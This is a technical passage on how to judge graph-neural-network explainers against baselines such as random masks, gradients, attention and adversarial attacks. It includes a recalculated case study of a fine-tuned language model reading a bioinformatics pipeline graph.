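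They then removed weights one after another until the label changed, using four orders: descending attention, random, descending gradient, and descending product of gradient and attention. The gradient measures how the score for the predicted label changes when an attention weight changes slightly. Attention order often needed fewer removals than random order, but gradient order usually needed fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

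An explainer tested only against random removal could therefore look good while doing worse than a gradient that takes one backward pass to compute. The result also depends on the model, since attention was about as good as the gradient or better in models without an encoder. A recurrent encoder probably spreads information from a few words across many positions, so removing one position loses little. Something similar may happen in graph networks, since after a few layers each node's vector contains information from its neighbours. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer and did not study the multi-headed attention of transformers.

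If attention tracks importance, masks of the lowest-attention edges should change the output less often than random masks. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. When representations were removed from a standard LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the label often changed only after the removals reached those with low attention, so these still played a significant role. Late changes are natural, according to the paper, in tasks such as paraphrase detection, where a model has to use the whole sentence.

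### Gradients and their signs

The gradient rule deletes the edges with the largest positive gradients. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the score of the current prediction changes with the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix, treated as an adjustable weight that is currently 1. A positive gradient means that lowering the weight slightly would lower the score.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* studies an even simpler rule called Positive Gradients, which selects every edge whose gradient is positive, regardless of the gradient's size. The paper compares this rule with GNNExplainer, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to preserve the prediction. If an edge's gradient stays positive over the whole range from 0 to 1, increasing the weight always helps, so the best weight is 1, while a gradient that stays negative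 makes the best weight 0. For a linear network with one layer, the paper proves that GNNExplainer's objective selects exactly the edges that contribute positively.

The paper compares two masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their scores are proportional. In one task, a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours in a graph of mostly grey nodes. The similarity between Positive Gradients and GNNExplainer was 0.998, with a small threshold to exclude irrelevant edges. In a second task, a four-layer network predicts how many hops a node is from the nearest infected node, and the similarity was 0.847. For an example node in Cora, a citation network, it was 0.957.

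These figures should also be compared with chance. If a share p of the edges have positive gradients, the expected similarity to the Positive Gradients mask is about 0.87√p for uniformly random scores and √p for a mask that marks every edge. With p = 0.5, these are 0.61 and 0.71. A similarity of 0.847 would be unimpressive if 72% of the edges had positive gradients, because marking every edge would score as high. The paper's plots include random scores and the full mask for comparison. In the red-and-blue task, most edges lead to grey nodes, so p is small and 0.998 is far above chance.

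Positive Gradients does not fix the size of the mask, so it must be adapted before it can serve as a control for a deletion. Suppose an explanation deletes three edges, and nine edges in the pool have positive gradients. An experimenter can draw three of the nine at random, which gives 84 possible masks. If the explanation does no better than these masks, knowing which edges support the prediction is enough to match it.

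A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, whereas deleting the edge takes its weight from 1 to 0. The paper checked whether gradients change sign along the way and found that few did in node classification but almost all did in graph classification. A gradient rule therefore predicts the effect of deletions less reliably when the model labels whole graphs, so beating it there is less of an achievement.

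### Removing one edge at a time

Occlusion directly measures the effect of deleting each edge. The experimenter removes one edge, records how far the score falls, and restores the edge before moving on to the next. This takes one model run per edge, so large neighbourhoods require much more computation than small ones. An average Tree-Cycles neighbourhood takes only 20 runs, but an average BA-Shapes neighbourhood takes 1,107, more than twice as many as CF-GNNExplainer's 500 steps.

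Occlusion fails when evidence is redundant. For example, dinitrobenzene is a ring with two nitro groups and has 12 bonds, excluding those to hydrogen. When the earlier nitro-group model is applied to it, no single deletion changes the prediction, so every bond scores zero and the two bonds to delete have to be picked at random. A random pair breaks both groups with probability 9/66, or 14%.

A greedy search does better by recalculating the scores after each deletion. Half of the bonds belong to a nitro group, so the first deletion breaks one of the groups half the time. The recalculated scores then identify the bonds in the other group, which raises the success rate for two deletions to 50%. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) reports that interventions from its greedy method, CF-Greedy, covered more cases than those from two optimised explainers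 on nearly all datasets, without tuning for each dataset. CF-Greedy can change both node features and edges, but one of the two explainers cannot, so the gain may not come entirely from the greedy search.

Trying every combination is feasible for small edits. For graph classification, Villia and colleagues use a baseline called Random that tries all combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until one changes the prediction. Despite its name, it is a much stronger baseline than a random mask, and it would find a counterfactual for dinitrobenzene every time.

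### How the rules ranked in GraphFramEx

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) is an early, broad comparison of simple rules and explainers. It tested 12 methods for node classification, including random scores, distance, personalised PageRank, occlusion, GNNExplainer and Saliency, which uses gradients with respect to node features. The main experiments used graph convolutional networks, with 100 test nodes per dataset, five random seeds and explanations of 10 edges. The overall score is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and one minus Fidelity−, so a method scores well only if removing its explanation changes the prediction and keeping only the explanation preserves it.

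Personalised PageRank performed best on five synthetic benchmarks but poorly on ten real datasets, such as citation networks and linked web pages. Saliency had the highest overall score on the real datasets, although it was among the least accurate methods on the synthetic ones. Occlusion scored best when the aim was to explain the model's own predictions with an unweighted set of edges, but it took about 10,000 times as long as Saliency.

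The synthetic benchmarks favour PageRank because they define the correct answer as the motif around the target. Their node features are also constant, so feature-based gradients provide little information. The model may not use the motif, however. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) kept only part of a BA-Shapes neighbourhood and measured the entropy of the prediction, where lower means more certain. For nodes in the middle of a house motif, entropy was 0.96 with the motif alone and 0.93 with the entire neighbourhood. For the top node, it was 1.21 with the motif alone, hardly better than the 1.25 with only the target node. Recovering the motif is therefore weak evidence that a rule has found what the model depends on.

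Fidelity+ is the relevant score for counterfactuals. On the real datasets, only Saliency, distance and occlusion exceeded 0.6 in any of Amara and colleagues' four settings. The distance rule did so without using the model, while none of the dedicated graph explainers did so at all. However, most of those explainers aim to preserve a prediction rather than change it.

The ranking changed again on a graph of eBay transactions with about 289,000 nodes, where GNNExplainer was by far the best method for explaining correctly identified fraud. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it scores edges and node features separately. Since no rule was best on every dataset, an explainer that beats one rule on one dataset could still lose to another rule, or to the same rule on other data.

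### Adversarial attacks as a strong comparison

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that makes a model give a wrong answer. It differs from a counterfactual search mainly in its purpose. For example, a change that corrects a wrong prediction is a counterfactual but not a successful attack. Attacks are designed to change predictions with few edits, and the edits need not be informative to a person. This makes attacks a strong baseline for testing the claim that an explainer finds minimal changes.

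Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, compared counterfactual explainers with two attacks. For node classification they used Nettack on BA-Shapes, restricting it to deleting edges within three hops of the target so that it had the same options as the explainers. With few deletions, Nettack changed more predictions than the explainers did. The paper shows this comparison as a plot, but it also lists the explainers' average results:

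| Explainer | BA-Shapes: changed | Edges deleted | Tree-Cycles: changed | Edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 61% | 2.39 | 79% | 2.09 |
| CF², counterfactual version | 72% | 7.76 | 100% | 3.60 |
| CF², balanced version | 73% | 5.70 | 100% | 6.56 |

The balanced version of CF² also searches for edges sufficient for the original prediction. When Mohammadi and colleagues compared the explainers at equal sizes, CF-GNNExplainer did better with few deletions, and CF² did better with more.

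For graph classification, GCFExplainer outperformed an attack called Meta Attack on Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules. GCFExplainer searches for a small set of counterfactual graphs that lie close to as many of the input graphs as possible. It covered a larger share of the molecules, with smaller changes. The evidence that attacks can beat explainers therefore comes from one attack on one synthetic node-classification dataset.

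*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks more widely, on six node-classification datasets with a limit of five edits. Among ten methods, Nettack had an average rank of 3.3 for changing predictions, ahead of CF-GNNExplainer at 4.7. But Nettack and a second attack, GOttack, shared the worst average ranks for edit size (8.8) and plausibility (8.0), while CF-GNNExplainer ranked 2.0 and 2.3. The attacks could also add edges, whereas CF-GNNExplainer could only delete them.

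That difference can decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. An applicant with an income of 6 and three connections fails only the second condition, so no deletion can turn the rejection into an approval.

An attack restricted to the explainer's edits can also supply the best known mask for the normalised score described earlier. If the attack finds a smaller mask that works, the explanation is not minimal, but it may still be more useful, for example if the attack's mask produces an unrealistic graph.

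### Reading the order of explainer, rule and random mask

A rule usually gives one mask per input, so it has no null distribution of its own. An experimenter can instead rank the rule's mask and the explanation against the same random masks, then compare the two with a paired test across inputs.

| Order of effects | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Explainer > rule > random | The explainer finds something that the rule misses |
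| Explainer ≈ rule > random | The rule does as well for less effort |
| Rule > explainer > random | The explainer finds relevant edges but misses better ones |
| Explainer > random > rule | The rule's hypothesis fails here, so beating the rule means little |
| Random > explainer | The explainer may have a different goal or a narrower choice of edits |
| All about equal | Nearly every mask works, nearly none does, or the data are too few |

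The explainer and the rule can tie while choosing different edges. If each changes the prediction for 60 of 100 graphs but only 30 of those graphs are common to both, each succeeds on 30 where the other fails, so the explainer still adds to what the rule finds. If they succeed on the same graphs with nearly identical masks, the explainer is probably just reproducing the rule with more computation.

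The lowest-attention rule is expected to do worse than random, and this result supports the hypothesis that attention tracks importance. When another rule does worse than random, there are several possible explanations. The rule may rank edges in reverse order of importance, as the degree rule can in a graph convolutional network. It may delete edges that count against the current prediction, which makes the model more confident. Or it may concentrate its deletions in one part of the graph while another part still supports the same prediction. In dinitrobenzene, for example, deleting two edges from the same nitro group never changes the prediction, although deleting a random pair changes it 14% of the time.

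Reversing a rule that does worse than random reliably fixes only the first of these problems. An experimenter who reverses a rule should test it on new graphs, because choosing the direction after seeing the results gives the rule an unfair advantage. The same applies to reporting the best of several rules. Choosing the best of five rules for each graph is a search with five attempts, so the explainer should also get at least five.

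When random masks outperform an explainer, the first thing to check is whether the explainer is designed to change predictions, since GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are not. The kinds of edits each method makes also matter, and they probably did when random edits outperformed CF-GNNExplainer on COX2. If random masks still do better when the goals, edits and sizes match, the explainer is directing the search away from the edges that affect the prediction.

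## A worked case from a language model given a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that used most of the controls described so far. They gave a language model a graph of bioinformatics software, deleted parts of the graph, and compared their explainer's mask with random, type-matched and attention-based masks. Their paper lists the tools the model named after each deletion, so a reader can recalculate the scores.

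### The pipeline and the model

The graph describes a pipeline for transcript assembly, which reconstructs a cell's RNA molecules from short sequenced fragments. Wang and colleagues defined the graph by hand from standard practice. Its nodes include software tools and the NCBI database, a public archive of genetic data. Its edges show each tool's inputs and outputs and the sources of the data.

A template turns the graph into text for the prompt, and the experimenters extract the tool names from the model's answer. With the full graph, the answer contains four tools. Hisat2 aligns the fragments to a genome, Samtools processes the alignments, Scallop assembles them into transcripts, and Gffcompare checks the transcripts against known ones.

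Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter has 6.8 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the total, and its training data centred on workflows that use Scallop. Comparing the model with and without the adapter shows what fine-tuning changed. Both versions named the same four tools when they received the full graph.

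### How the explainer chooses its mask

The explainer gives every node and edge a weight m between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "keep". It then adjusts the weights to make the text of the masked graph as different as possible from the text of the original:

text change = 1 − cos(TF-IDF(original text), TF-IDF(masked text))

TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with extra weight for words that are rare in other texts. The cosine is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. Wang and colleagues chose TF-IDF because pretrained embedding models, which are designed to capture meaning, were not sensitive enough to differences between pipelines. An optional factor increases the reward for deleting nodes that resemble the prompt.

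Five other terms shape the mask:

| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Charges for each node and edge kept | 0.1 for nodes, 0.5 for edges, times a factor for type |
| Entropy | Pushes each m towards 0 or 1 | 0.05 |
| Structure preservation | Penalises keeping fewer edges than the number of tools minus one | 10 |
| Hard retention | Penalises dropping nodes or edges marked as essential | 10 |
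| Smoothness | Keeps each edge's m close to a weighted average of its two nodes' values | 5 |

The text change has a weight of 400, so it dominates. Increasing it by 0.01 is worth 4 points, whereas keeping an edge that records a tool's input or output carries a penalty of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, eight times the 0.25 points for a download edge. The explainer therefore searches mainly for the deletion that changes the wording most. The sparsity term rewards deletion and only the structural penalties limit it, although Wang and colleagues describe the goal as a minimal change to the graph. The graph became sparser as training went on.

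The language model plays no part in this training, so the mask is the same with and without the adapter, and would be the same for any other model given this text. The distance and degree rules don't depend on the model either, since they use only the graph. Evidence about the model can come only from running it on the masked graph afterwards.

This makes the random masks a fairer comparison in one way. Unlike CF-GNNExplainer, this explainer tested no masks on the model, so single random masks are a suitable control. The exception would be if Wang and colleagues adjusted the loss weights after seeing the model's answers.

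The mask that came out of this process removed Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare, among other parts of the graph.

### The controls and the recalculated scores

Wang and colleagues drew eight random masks with the same counts as the learned mask. Two removed nodes with their edges, two removed only edges, and two removed both. The other two, one for nodes and one for both nodes and edges, also matched the types of the removed nodes. Two further masks removed the nodes with the highest and lowest attention, again with matching types. They gave each masked graph to both versions of the model.

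The paper's main score is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tools that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Since the original answer has four tools, an answer that keeps j of them and adds a new names has an overlap of

j / (4 + a)

A low overlap means the answer changed a lot. The table gives the scores recalculated from the paper's list of answers. NCBI counts as a new name wherever it appears, because it was not in the original answer.

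| Mask | Fine-tuned: kept | New | Overlap | No adapter: kept | New | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Random nodes, first draw | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random nodes, second draw | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Random nodes, type-matched | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Random edges, first draw | 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Random edges, second draw | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
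| Random nodes and edges, first draw | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random nodes and edges, second draw | 2 | 5 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random nodes and edges, type-matched | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Highest attention | 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Lowest attention | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The recalculated scores for the fine-tuned model agree with the two in the paper's text, about 0.10 for the learned mask and 0.14 for highest attention. The paper also measures how well the order of the tools matches, but its list gives some answers alphabetically, so readers can't check those scores. A cosine score of 0.544 appears as a dissimilarity in the paper's text but as a similarity in its table, so its meaning is unclear.

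Wang and colleagues conclude that their mask substantially changes the fine-tuned model's answer, while most random masks cause "only marginal changes". They take this as evidence that the model absorbed structural knowledge during fine-tuning. They call the work a case study with initial results and list several future extensions.

The first part of this conclusion is correct for the fine-tuned model's answers, since the learned mask has the lowest overlap of all 11 masks. But "marginal" understates the random masks' effect. Their average overlap was 0.47, so more than half of the tools in a typical pair of answers appeared in only one of them. Three of the eight random masks reduced the overlap to 0.38 or less.

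### What eight draws can establish

For the fine-tuned model, the learned mask lowered the overlap more than any of the eight random masks did. The rank test therefore gives p = 1/9 ≈ 0.11. This is the smallest value possible with eight draws, so no explanation could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

Without the adapter, one random mask ties with the learned mask, so p = 2/9 ≈ 0.22. This result also depends on whether NCBI counts as a tool. If it doesn't, the learned mask's overlap rises to 0.50 and matches that of three random masks, which gives p = 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The fine-tuned model's p-value stays at 0.11 either way.

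Pooling the eight draws is generous, because they come from five procedures that each test a different null hypothesis. Three of the procedures have two draws each, so p cannot fall below 0.33 for any of them. The type-matched mask of nodes and edges is the closest match to the learned mask, which also removes both, but it has only one draw, so p cannot fall below 0.5.

More draws would give a firmer result for this pipeline but not for others. Wang and colleagues chose a pipeline built around Scallop, the main tool in the fine-tuning data. The model might respond differently to a pipeline that appeared less in its training data.

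### Deleted names and new names

A language model can omit a tool from its answer simply because the tool's name is no longer in the prompt. Suppose a model only copies the tool names it finds, and the graph has 12 nodes, four of them tools. An explanation deletes three of the tools, which leaves one name to copy and an overlap of 0.25 with the original answer. A random mask of three nodes deletes only one tool on average, so its average overlap is 0.75. Four of the 220 possible masks delete three tools, so the explanation has a p-value of 4/220 ≈ 0.02.

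That result would be statistically significant, even though the model doesn't use the connections between the tools. But with type-matched masks as the control, p = 1, because each of those masks also deletes three tools and leaves an overlap of 0.25.

Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The learned mask removed Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare, and the fine-tuned model's answer omitted those three. It still included Hisat2, the only one of the original four tools not named in the paper as deleted. If Hisat2 did remain in the prompt, copying alone would explain the loss of the other three and give an overlap of 0.25. The remaining drop, from 0.25 to 0.10, comes from the six new names.

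Copying cannot explain every result. Without the adapter, the model named Gffcompare even though the learned mask had removed it. The model may have supplied the name from its own knowledge, or the name may have remained elsewhere in the text. With the type-matched random masks, the fine-tuned model also kept three of the four original tools, so deleting nodes of the same types did not always have the same effect.

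The result of the first random edge mask is even harder to explain by copying. The mask deleted no nodes, yet the fine-tuned model dropped Scallop and Gffcompare and added six names, for an overlap of 0.20. The model may rely on the connections between tools, or the template may mention only nodes that still have an edge, so deleting edges can delete names too. The answer may also have varied by chance.

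The new names also affect the comparison with attention. The highest-attention mask and the learned mask each left one original tool in the fine-tuned model's answer. Their overlaps, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, differ only because the answer contained three new names after the highest-attention mask and six after the learned mask. By the share of original tools lost, the highest-attention rule, which takes one model run, did as well as the trained explainer.

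Jaccard overlap also counts every new name the same way. StringTie and Cufflinks, which both appear in the answer after the learned mask, assemble transcripts as Scallop does. Replacing Scallop with StringTie still gives a working pipeline, but replacing it with BLAST, which searches for similar sequences, does not. Grouping the tools by function and scoring each function separately would distinguish these cases. By that measure, the answer after the learned mask kept at least two of the four original steps, alignment and assembly.

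### What the adapter contributed

Across the 11 masked prompts, the fine-tuned model added 27 names besides NCBI, while the version without the adapter added one. The learned mask accounts for only six of the 27, and three of the random masks account for 14. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model more likely to name other tools when the graph is damaged, whether or not the explainer chose the damage.

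A claim about fine-tuning calls for a score that compares the two versions. One option is the overlap without the adapter minus the overlap with it. For the learned mask this is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The second random mask of nodes and edges comes close, at 0.28, and the second random edge mask scores 0.25. The learned mask still ranks first, so p is again 0.11, but most of the margin over the best random mask has gone. (Leaving out NCBI widens the margin to 0.40 against 0.28.)

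Wang and colleagues also look for traces of the deleted tools in the adapter's weights. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix of the original model. For a word fragment with the vector e, they calculate the shift

Δ = B · A · e

and use its length as a measure of how much fine-tuning affected that fragment. The length is 0.0102 for Scallop, 0.0041 for Gffcompare and 0.0031 for Samtools. They read this as agreement between the learned mask and the changes made by fine-tuning.

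One would expect training data about Scallop to produce its large shift, whichever nodes the explainer selected. A test of the agreement would compare the average shift of the three deleted tools with the averages for other sets of three. If the graph contains only the four tools in the original answer, there are only four sets of three, including the deleted one, so p cannot be lower than 0.25.

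Wang and colleagues' evidence on attention has a similar gap. Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare each received an average attention weight below 0.002, and they infer that attention misses tools that matter. But a token's attention weights add up to 1 across all the tokens it can attend to, so with 600 tokens the average weight is about 0.0017, and a weight of 0.0015 would be ordinary. The masking results for the fine-tuned model also count against the inference, because deleting high-attention nodes changed the model's answer more than any of the eight random masks did.

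Wang and colleagues object that the effect of the highest-attention mask is hard to interpret, because it could come from losing the masked nodes or from disrupting the structure around them. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the learned mask.

### Whether the answer would have changed anyway

The paper lists one answer for each prompt and version of the model, with no repeat runs on the unmasked graph. The two versions agree on the unmasked graph, which is mild evidence that the original answer is stable, but this does not show how often a second run would have produced a different set of tools. Swapping a single tool for another lowers the overlap to 3/5 = 0.60, the same overlap that two of the eight random masks produced in the fine-tuned model.

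*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 8-billion-parameter model, without Wang and colleagues' adapter, on mathematics and programming problems. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer. It tested the model under 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and number of prompts processed together.

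On a set of problems from a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across the 12 combinations in one common 16-bit number format, and 6.0 points in another. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was practically zero. The variation comes from rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks. In one example, the top two candidates had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Once the model picks a different token, the rest of the answer can diverge.

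These figures do not transfer directly to lists of software tools. If Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding on a single machine with fixed settings, rerunning the same prompt might well have given the same answer every time. Even then, an irrelevant edit to the prompt could change the answer if rounding errors can change which token the model picks, because those errors are tiny compared with a change in wording. The experimenter therefore also needs to know how much the answer changes when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter, such as listing the same edges in a different order.

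Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several answers and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run. NVIDIA also advises running several tests and averaging the results, in its documentation page for the model (*deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*).

### Related studies that query the model for every deletion

Two related studies score each part of a graph by deleting it and rerunning the language model. Both explain systems that look up information in a knowledge graph before answering a question, and neither is a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' experiment.

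In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) built a graph of 53,411 medical entities. For each multiple-choice question, their system finds the shortest path between the entities that the question mentions and turns it into text to guide a search for relevant documents. They then remove one node, one edge or one sub-path (usually two nodes and the edge between them) at a time. Removing a sub-path had the largest impact in 57 of 128 cases from one set of exam questions, compared with 41 for nodes and 30 for edges. In a second set, it had the largest impact in 23 of 37 cases. As Balanos and colleagues note, removing a sub-path removes more of the text, so this ranking partly reflects size.

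Trying every single deletion on a path covers all of them, so it needs no random draws. It does need repeat runs, as an example in the paper shows. Given the original path, from pulmonary hypoplasia through persistent pulmonary hypertension to oligohydramnios, the model chose option A. When the experimenters deleted only the second edge's label, it switched to option C. When they deleted the whole second half of the path, including that label, it went back to A.

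This pattern could come from a real interaction between the parts, from chance, or from broken text. Deleting the label left two entities joined by a bare dash, but deleting the whole sub-path left a well-formed statement. A pipeline prompt could have the same mismatch if a random mask leaves fragments while the explainer's mask removes complete statements.

*XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score instead of checking whether the answer changed. The importance of a node or edge is one minus the similarity between the original answer and the answer generated after deleting it. The paper compares this method with one that deletes words or sentences from text, but not with random masks.

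To check the scores, Li and colleagues treat a node or edge as truly important if its text resembles the original answer. By this standard, deleting nodes gives an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for deleting words. But the standard has the same copying problem. A node whose name appears in the answer counts as important by definition, and deleting that name is also an easy way to change the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on semantic similarity may introduce bias.

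They also replace an entity's name with a synonym without changing the graph's structure, which would make a useful control for the pipeline experiment. An experimenter could replace "Scallop" with a neutral label such as "Tool C" and keep all its edges. If this changes the answer as much as deleting the node does, the model depends on the name more than on the tool's place in the pipeline.

### A stronger version of the experiment

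A more informative experiment would need many pipelines, enough draws from each control, and repeat runs without any mask. The following design is one possibility:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Pipelines | 100, each with at least ten tools, half of them without Scallop |
| Learned mask | One per pipeline, with all settings fixed in advance |
| Uniform control | 19 masks with the same numbers of nodes and edges |
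| Type-matched control | 19 masks that also match the types of nodes and edges |
| Text-matched control | 19 masks that also remove as many tools from the original answer, and within 5% as many tokens |
| Attention rules | One highest-attention and one lowest-attention mask |
| Answers per mask | 5 from each version of the model |
| Unmasked runs | 10 with the original prompt and 10 with its lines in random order, for each version |

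One hundred independent pipelines would give the test the same power as the 100 graphs considered earlier, but the analysis should group pipelines that share most of their tools. Requiring at least ten tools per pipeline avoids over-matching. If a pipeline has four tools and the explanation removes three, a type-matched mask can remove only four possible sets of tools, one of which is the set in the explanation. With ten tools, there are 120 possible sets.

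A mask's score would be one minus the average overlap between its five answers and the ten answers to the original prompt. The ten reordered prompts, scored in the same way, show how much the answer changes when nothing important is missing. Reporting the original tools lost separately from the new names added would help, since a single overlap figure mixes the two.

With five answers for each of 60 masks, plus 20 unmasked runs, each pipeline requires 320 answers per version of the model. Two versions and 100 pipelines bring the total to 64,000. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens and the hardware generates 2,000 tokens a second, the experiment takes about nine hours. Longer chains of reasoning would increase the time in proportion.

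The main test, chosen before any results are in, should compare the learned mask with text-matched masks on the fine-tuned model. If the learned mask beats the uniform masks but not the type-matched ones, deleting tools matters but the explainer's choice among them does not. If it beats the type-matched masks but not the text-matched ones, its advantage probably comes from removing more text or more of the names in the original answer.

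To test the claim about fine-tuning, the experimenter would calculate the difference between the two versions for every mask and find the learned mask's percentile among the text-matched controls. If the learned mask changes both versions' answers equally, the model probably had the dependency before fine-tuning. The pipelines without Scallop would then show whether any effect of the adapter extends beyond the tool its training centred on.

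## Unnatural graphs and tests that retrain the model

Deleting edges removes information from a graph, but it can also produce an out-of-distribution graph, one unlike any in the model's training data. A model trained on whole molecules can't be expected to give sensible outputs for fragments. Its output may change because the fragment differs from the training molecules, even if the deleted bonds were irrelevant.

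This effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

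Random masks are often not comparable with an explainer's masks, because the two leave graphs that are unnatural to different degrees. Matching the masks on the number of pieces they leave removes only one of the differences between those graphs.

### Bias in both directions

Random masks can look too good because they produce unnatural graphs. In the ImageNet example, random removal reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so even a perfect explainer could have beaten it by only half a percentage point. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show a similar problem in *GInX-Eval* on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset where a model has to tell whether a graph contains house-shaped or grid-shaped motifs. They deleted edges in the worst possible order, starting with those outside the motifs. Accuracy fell, but it stayed level once they had fine-tuned the model on the reduced graphs. Random masks consist mostly of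 edges outside the motifs, so without fine-tuning their scores include drops in accuracy that have nothing to do with the motifs.

The bias can also favour the explainer. An explainer that searches for a changed prediction may settle on strange graphs because they change the prediction easily. This happened with the mislabelled trees described earlier, where CF-GNNExplainer beat random edits on Tree-Cycles by finding the model's mistakes.

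### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). For graphs, it works as follows:

1. Train a model, and run the explainer on every graph in the training and test sets.
2. Rank each graph's edges by importance and delete the top fraction, for example 10%.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training graphs, or fine-tune the old one.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
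5. Repeat with larger fractions.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with random importance scores.

The retrained model was trained on reduced graphs, so they are no longer outside its training distribution. The explainer beats chance if removing what it selects lowers accuracy more than random removal does.

Hooker and colleagues developed the test on images. They used three datasets, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy means the method found more informative pixels.

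| Pixels removed by | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random choice | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter (finds outlines) | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
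| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

Three widely used methods (Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than both random choice and a filter that ignores the model at nearly every fraction of pixels removed, although Guided Backprop did slightly better than random choice at 10%. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both calculate the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares and VarGrad takes the variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

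Part of the explainers' poor results may come from the test itself. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If a mask blanks out the shape of a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the hole. A random mask has no such pattern, so this leak makes explainers look worse than random. The leak might help to explain an odd result for plain SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy gradients without squaring them. When the 90% of pixels it ranked most important were removed from Food 101 images, a new network trained on them still reached 83.14% accuracy.

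Deleting edges from a graph can leak its label in the same way. In BA-2Motifs, every graph contains either a cycle of five edges or a house of six. If a perfect explainer deletes five edges from every graph, the cycles disappear but one edge of each house remains. A retrained model could learn to classify the graphs by that edge.

### Random removal on six graph datasets

*GInX-Eval* applies the procedure to graph classification but fine-tunes the original model instead of training a new one. It removes edges in steps of 10% and reports one minus the test accuracy, so a high score means the removed edges were informative. Amara, El-Assady and Ying tested 12 explainers and three reference rankings, called Random, Truth and Inverse. Random gives every edge a random score, Truth ranks the edges of the known explanation first, and Inverse ranks them last.

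Explainers differ in how many edges they score above zero, and beyond that number the order of deletion is arbitrary. To avoid this, the paper compares explainers at a fraction just above the size of the true explanation:

| Dataset | Graphs | True explanation | Its share of edges | Fraction removed for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | House or cycle | 21.6% | 30% |
| BA-HouseGrid | 2,000 | Houses or grids | 6.5% | 10% |
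| MUTAG | 2,951 | Nitro and amino groups | 3.9% | 10% |
| Benzene | 12,000 | Benzene rings | 17.5% | 20% |
| MNISTbin | 14,780 | Pixels of the digit 0 or 1 | 23.5% | 30% |
| BBBP | 2,039 | Unknown | – | 30% |

Random removal took out more informative edges than GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer. The paper is inconsistent about RCExplainer and PGExplainer, because a later passage says they perform well on the same score. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, GSAT and D4Explainer did about as well as Random and Truth.

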